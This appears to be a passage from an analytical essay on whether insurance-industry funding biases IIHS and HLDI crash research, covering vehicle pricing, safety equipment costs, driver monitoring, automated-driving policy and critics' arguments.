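The same mismatch may affect the price of insuring heavy vehicles. Streetsblog's *How Auto Insurers Subsidize Car Carnage* (2020) says that insurers charge far less to cover SUVs, pickups and minivans than smaller cars, which are less deadly to pedestrians and cyclists. Ben-Shahar and Logue attribute this to the protection a heavy vehicle gives the people inside it, which makes their injuries cheaper to cover. Liability coverage should cost more for a heavy vehicle because it does more harm to others, but a low policy limit weakens that effect. The premium may accurately reflect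 the insurer's costs and still encourage people to buy vehicles that are more dangerous to others.

IIHS has petitioned NHTSA for braking systems that detect pedestrians in the dark and for antilock brakes on motorcycles, and has pressed for technology to stop drunk driving. These measures mainly prevent deaths and serious injuries. If IIHS simply followed its funders' payouts, it would concentrate on bumper damage and parking-lot collisions.

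### Who pays for equipment and repairs

Car buyers pay for safety equipment when they buy the car, while insurers pay for most of the repairs and recover the money through premiums. A feature can therefore save insurers money without being worth its price to the owner.

Suppose a sensor adds $400 to the price of a car, prevents $90 of claims a year and adds $60 a year to the cost of the remaining repairs. The insurer saves $30 a year and pays nothing for the sensor. If it passes on the saving and keeps costs and profit at 30% of the premium, the owner pays about $43 less a year and needs more than nine years to recover the $400. The sensor may still be worth buying to avoid injuries and inconvenience, but insurers have a reason to support it even if most buyers would not choose it.

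The opposite conflict is also possible. If the sensor added $100 a year to repairs instead of $60, the insurer would lose money on a car that crashed less often. This is a realistic concern, because HLDI found that the average claim cost more for Mazdas with larger bundles of driver assistance. In his presentation, Moore compared such bundles' effects on both total losses and the number of claims. Insurers care most about total losses, but a driver has reason to care more about the number of crashes, since even a fully insured crash can cause pain and take up a week of the driver's time.

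Drivers and insurers agree more about the price of repairs. NAMIC supports the REPAIR Act, a Senate bill meant to give owners more choice over who fixes their cars and with which parts. More competition among repairers would lower insurers' costs and, eventually, premiums.

### Time, convenience and privacy

Claims data record what crashes cost, but not what people give up to avoid them. In the 1970s, for example, carmakers could for a time meet the seat belt rule by fitting an ignition interlock, which stopped the car from starting unless the belts were fastened. Most chose this option. Drivers disliked it so much that in 1974 Congress barred NHTSA from requiring interlocks or even accepting them as a way to comply. Insurers would have saved money if interlocks had made people wear belts, and would have lost none from the annoyance to drivers.

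Driverless cars raise the same issue with speed. NAMIC says that the average American spends more than 50 minutes a day behind the wheel. Driving 10% slower would add over five minutes a day to the same trips, or about 34 hours a year. The slower car might well be worth the extra time, but only the reduction in claims would affect an insurer's costs. Insurers also don't pay for most of the delay that crashes and stopped cars cause other people. NHTSA put the cost of travel delay from crashes at $26 billion for 2000.

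Convenience may also be the main reason to buy partial automation. Harkey compared it to heated seats, which people do pay for. Someone who drives two hours a day on the freeway might reasonably pay for a system that makes the trip less tiring, even if it doesn't prevent crashes, as long as it doesn't cause any.

Monitoring creates a harder conflict, because it can make people drive more safely. Jin and Vasserman explain that detailed driving data let insurers identify low-risk drivers more precisely than their usual methods. According to Trout, their research found that safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring for a possible discount, and then became 30% safer still. That benefits everyone on the road, but monitored drivers lose some privacy by giving the insurer a record of how they drive, and claims data don't capture that loss.

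### Data for research and data for prices

NAMIC's board adopted seven principles on automated driving in March 2019. The board supported automation that improves safety, and proposed dividing power between Washington and the states much as NAMIC has in its later statements on legislation. The second principle is that insurers should have crash and incident data for business purposes "including underwriting and rating", which means deciding whom to insure and how much to charge. The seventh is that there should be clear and workable rules on data security and privacy.

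The data insurers need for pricing only partly overlap with the data needed for safety research. Researchers could compare Waymo with human drivers without knowing who was riding, but an insurer pricing a family's policy would want to know how often that family used automation, on which roads and perhaps how attentively.

Better pricing can help careful drivers and discourage risky ones, but it can also just move money between customers. If an insurer learns that one driver is twice as risky as another who pays the same premium, it can raise the first driver's premium and lower the second's without preventing any crashes. Legislators could therefore require the data that researchers need without automatically giving insurers access to each driver's records.

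IIHS's 2026 requests to NHTSA concerned fleets and crashes, not individual driving histories. They serve the public's interest in knowing which cars are safe. NAMIC's second principle serves that interest too, but it also serves NAMIC members' interest in choosing customers and deciding what to charge them.

### If people stop buying car insurance

Automation threatens personal car insurance because it may prevent crashes and may make a manufacturer or fleet responsible for those that remain. A person who gives up a car for driverless taxis also no longer needs a policy. Avraham and Porat cite an estimate that the industry's largest line of business could shrink by 60% by 2050. The estimate accompanies a predicted 90% fall in fatal crashes, which nobody has yet shown.

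Some insurers would lose more than others. A company that mainly sells policies to families could lose most of its customers, while one that covers businesses could sell insurance to robotaxi fleets. A reinsurer might do well either way. NAMIC's sixth principle would leave liability to the states, "in line with existing liability constructs". That could protect familiar kinds of insurance, but it would also spare injured people from dealing with untested rules.

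The membership list that Moore showed in June 2025 reflects this mix. Alongside State Farm and the farm bureaus, it includes Swiss Re, Waymo's research partner, and Lemonade, which offers a discount for automated miles. Because Swiss Re is a member, its research is not entirely separate from that of IIHS. But most of the institute's money probably comes from big sellers of personal policies, which also have the most to lose from driverless taxis.

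If those companies controlled the results, the IIHS study of Waymo would probably have been less favorable.

### What critics say about IIHS

Avraham and Porat accuse insurers of trying to slow automated driving, and cite IIHS as an example. GM had asked for a temporary exemption from parts of 16 federal standards for a driverless car with no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *General Motors, LLC—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption*. IIHS objected to letting GM leave out the high-beam headlights. Avraham and Porat reply that a driverless car does not need them because it uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. They argue that requiring high beams could make it harder and more expensive to put such cars on the road.

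This leaves out part of the institute's reasoning. According to FenderBender's *IIHS* (2019), David Zuby of IIHS pointed out that GM planned to use cameras for some of the car's functions. Cameras, unlike radar and lidar, depend on light from elsewhere. GM could have run tests to find out whether this car's cameras needed high beams.

Zuby also wanted the car not to start a trip until every passenger had buckled up. This is close to the interlock that Congress rejected in 1974, and it shows that a safety institute will readily accept inconvenience to other people. The case for it is stronger in a taxi with no driver to remind passengers to wear their seat belts. The requirement would not keep driverless cars off the road.

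Avraham and Porat's evidence from prices is weaker. They note that some insurers quoted as much as $10,000 a year for a Tesla and about $4,000 for other luxury cars, and suggest that the difference reflects insurers' dislike of automation. But the Teslas were only partly automated, and an insurer that expected expensive repairs would have charged more whatever it thought of driverless cars. Avraham and Porat also acknowledge in a footnote that insurers might be defending their business against a threat rather than trying to preserve risk.

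Other critics have challenged the institute's finding that airbags reduced deaths in frontal crashes by 24% compared with seat belts alone. Reason (1996) reported that the economists Peterson, Hoffer and Millner found more injury and collision claims for cars with airbags than for cars without them. Peterson argued that people drove more aggressively because they felt protected.

Harless and Hoffer (2003), in *Testing for Offsetting Behavior and Adverse Recruitment Among Drivers of Airbag-Equipped Vehicles*, considered another explanation, that riskier drivers had chosen cars with airbags. Airbags could also have prevented deaths while causing more minor injuries, in which case both original findings could be right. The earlier research on injuries had used an insurance industry index of claims. Outsiders were thus able to challenge insurers' research with insurers' own figures, which is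 a good reason to publish such data.

Drivers might also object that insurers may gain from research that supports stricter enforcement, because they can raise a person's premium after a speeding ticket. Insurers would profit from the increase only if it exceeded the cost of the extra claims the driver was likely to make. Otherwise they would just be charging for a risk they had discovered. The objection is reasonable for any particular surcharge, but it does not show that a study of speeding is wrong.

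### Whether the findings follow the money

No published study seems to have measured how insurers' funding affects the results of crash research. The alternative is to compare what IIHS and HLDI found with the results each interest would lead insurers to hope for.

| Finding | Interest it suits | Interest it does not suit |
|---|---|---|
| AEB halves rear-end crashes | Fewer claims now | Higher premiums in the long run; cheap repairs |
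| No convincing crash benefit from partial automation | Avoiding pressure to give discounts | Selling discounted cover for automated miles, as Lemonade does |
| Driverless cars might prevent only a third of crashes if they drive like people | Protecting personal car insurance | Encouraging a technology that could reduce claims |
| Waymo's cars have 68% fewer police-reportable crashes | Fewer claims; new business from fleets | Protecting personal car insurance |

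Insurers have so many interests that a critic can find a motive for any result. An accusation of self-interest is useful only if the critic says in advance which interest they expect to prevail. Neither of the two simplest theories fits all four findings. If insurers wanted to discredit automation, it would be strange for them to publish the Waymo result. If they wanted to promote anything that might reduce claims, they would have reported more favorably on partial automation.

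The better defense of IIHS is that other people can check much of its work. It describes its methods, and peer-reviewed journals have published several of its main studies. Other researchers have reached broadly similar results on automatic emergency braking and rear-end crashes, partial automation, and Waymo, though some of them used the same data or had their own reasons to welcome the results.

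Peer reviewers do not normally repeat the work they review. Another team could check the Waymo study, for instance, by coding the same crash descriptions without knowing which company operated the car. That would test the researchers' judgment more directly than arguing about who paid them.

IIHS's public statements warrant more caution than its results. Harkey's remark about heated seats and his prediction that technology would not entirely replace drivers both went further than the research and were unfavorable to automation. They are a reason to read the study as well as the press release, though they do not prove that insurers influenced him.

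### The choice of questions

Funding can affect research without changing any result, because it influences what researchers study. IIHS and HLDI exist to reduce deaths, injuries and property damage from crashes. They have no comparable duty to find out whether driverless taxis help people who cannot drive, how much time passengers save or whether the cars block buses.

The usual measure, crashes per mile, also doesn't reflect changes in the amount of driving. Suppose a city's residents drive 100 million miles a year and have four crashes per million miles, or 400 crashes. Driverless cars that crashed half as often would reduce the total to 200. If cheap rides then increased travel by 50%, there would be 300 crashes and much more traffic. A better bus service that replaced a quarter of the original driving would also leave 300 crashes, if the rate for the remaining cars stayed the same and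 the buses added none. A study of crashes per mile would show that the driverless cars halved the risk, but it would show no benefit from the bus service.

Insurers have less reason to pay for research on bus service. A bus service would reduce claims, but people who sold their cars would also stop paying premiums. This doesn't mean that insurers suppressed such research, and an institute for highway safety would naturally concentrate on vehicles and roads. But peer review cannot correct the imbalance, because reviewers judge only the studies that researchers submit. Transport agencies, disability groups and city governments would have to pay for research on buses themselves or persuade someone without a stake in car insurance to do it.
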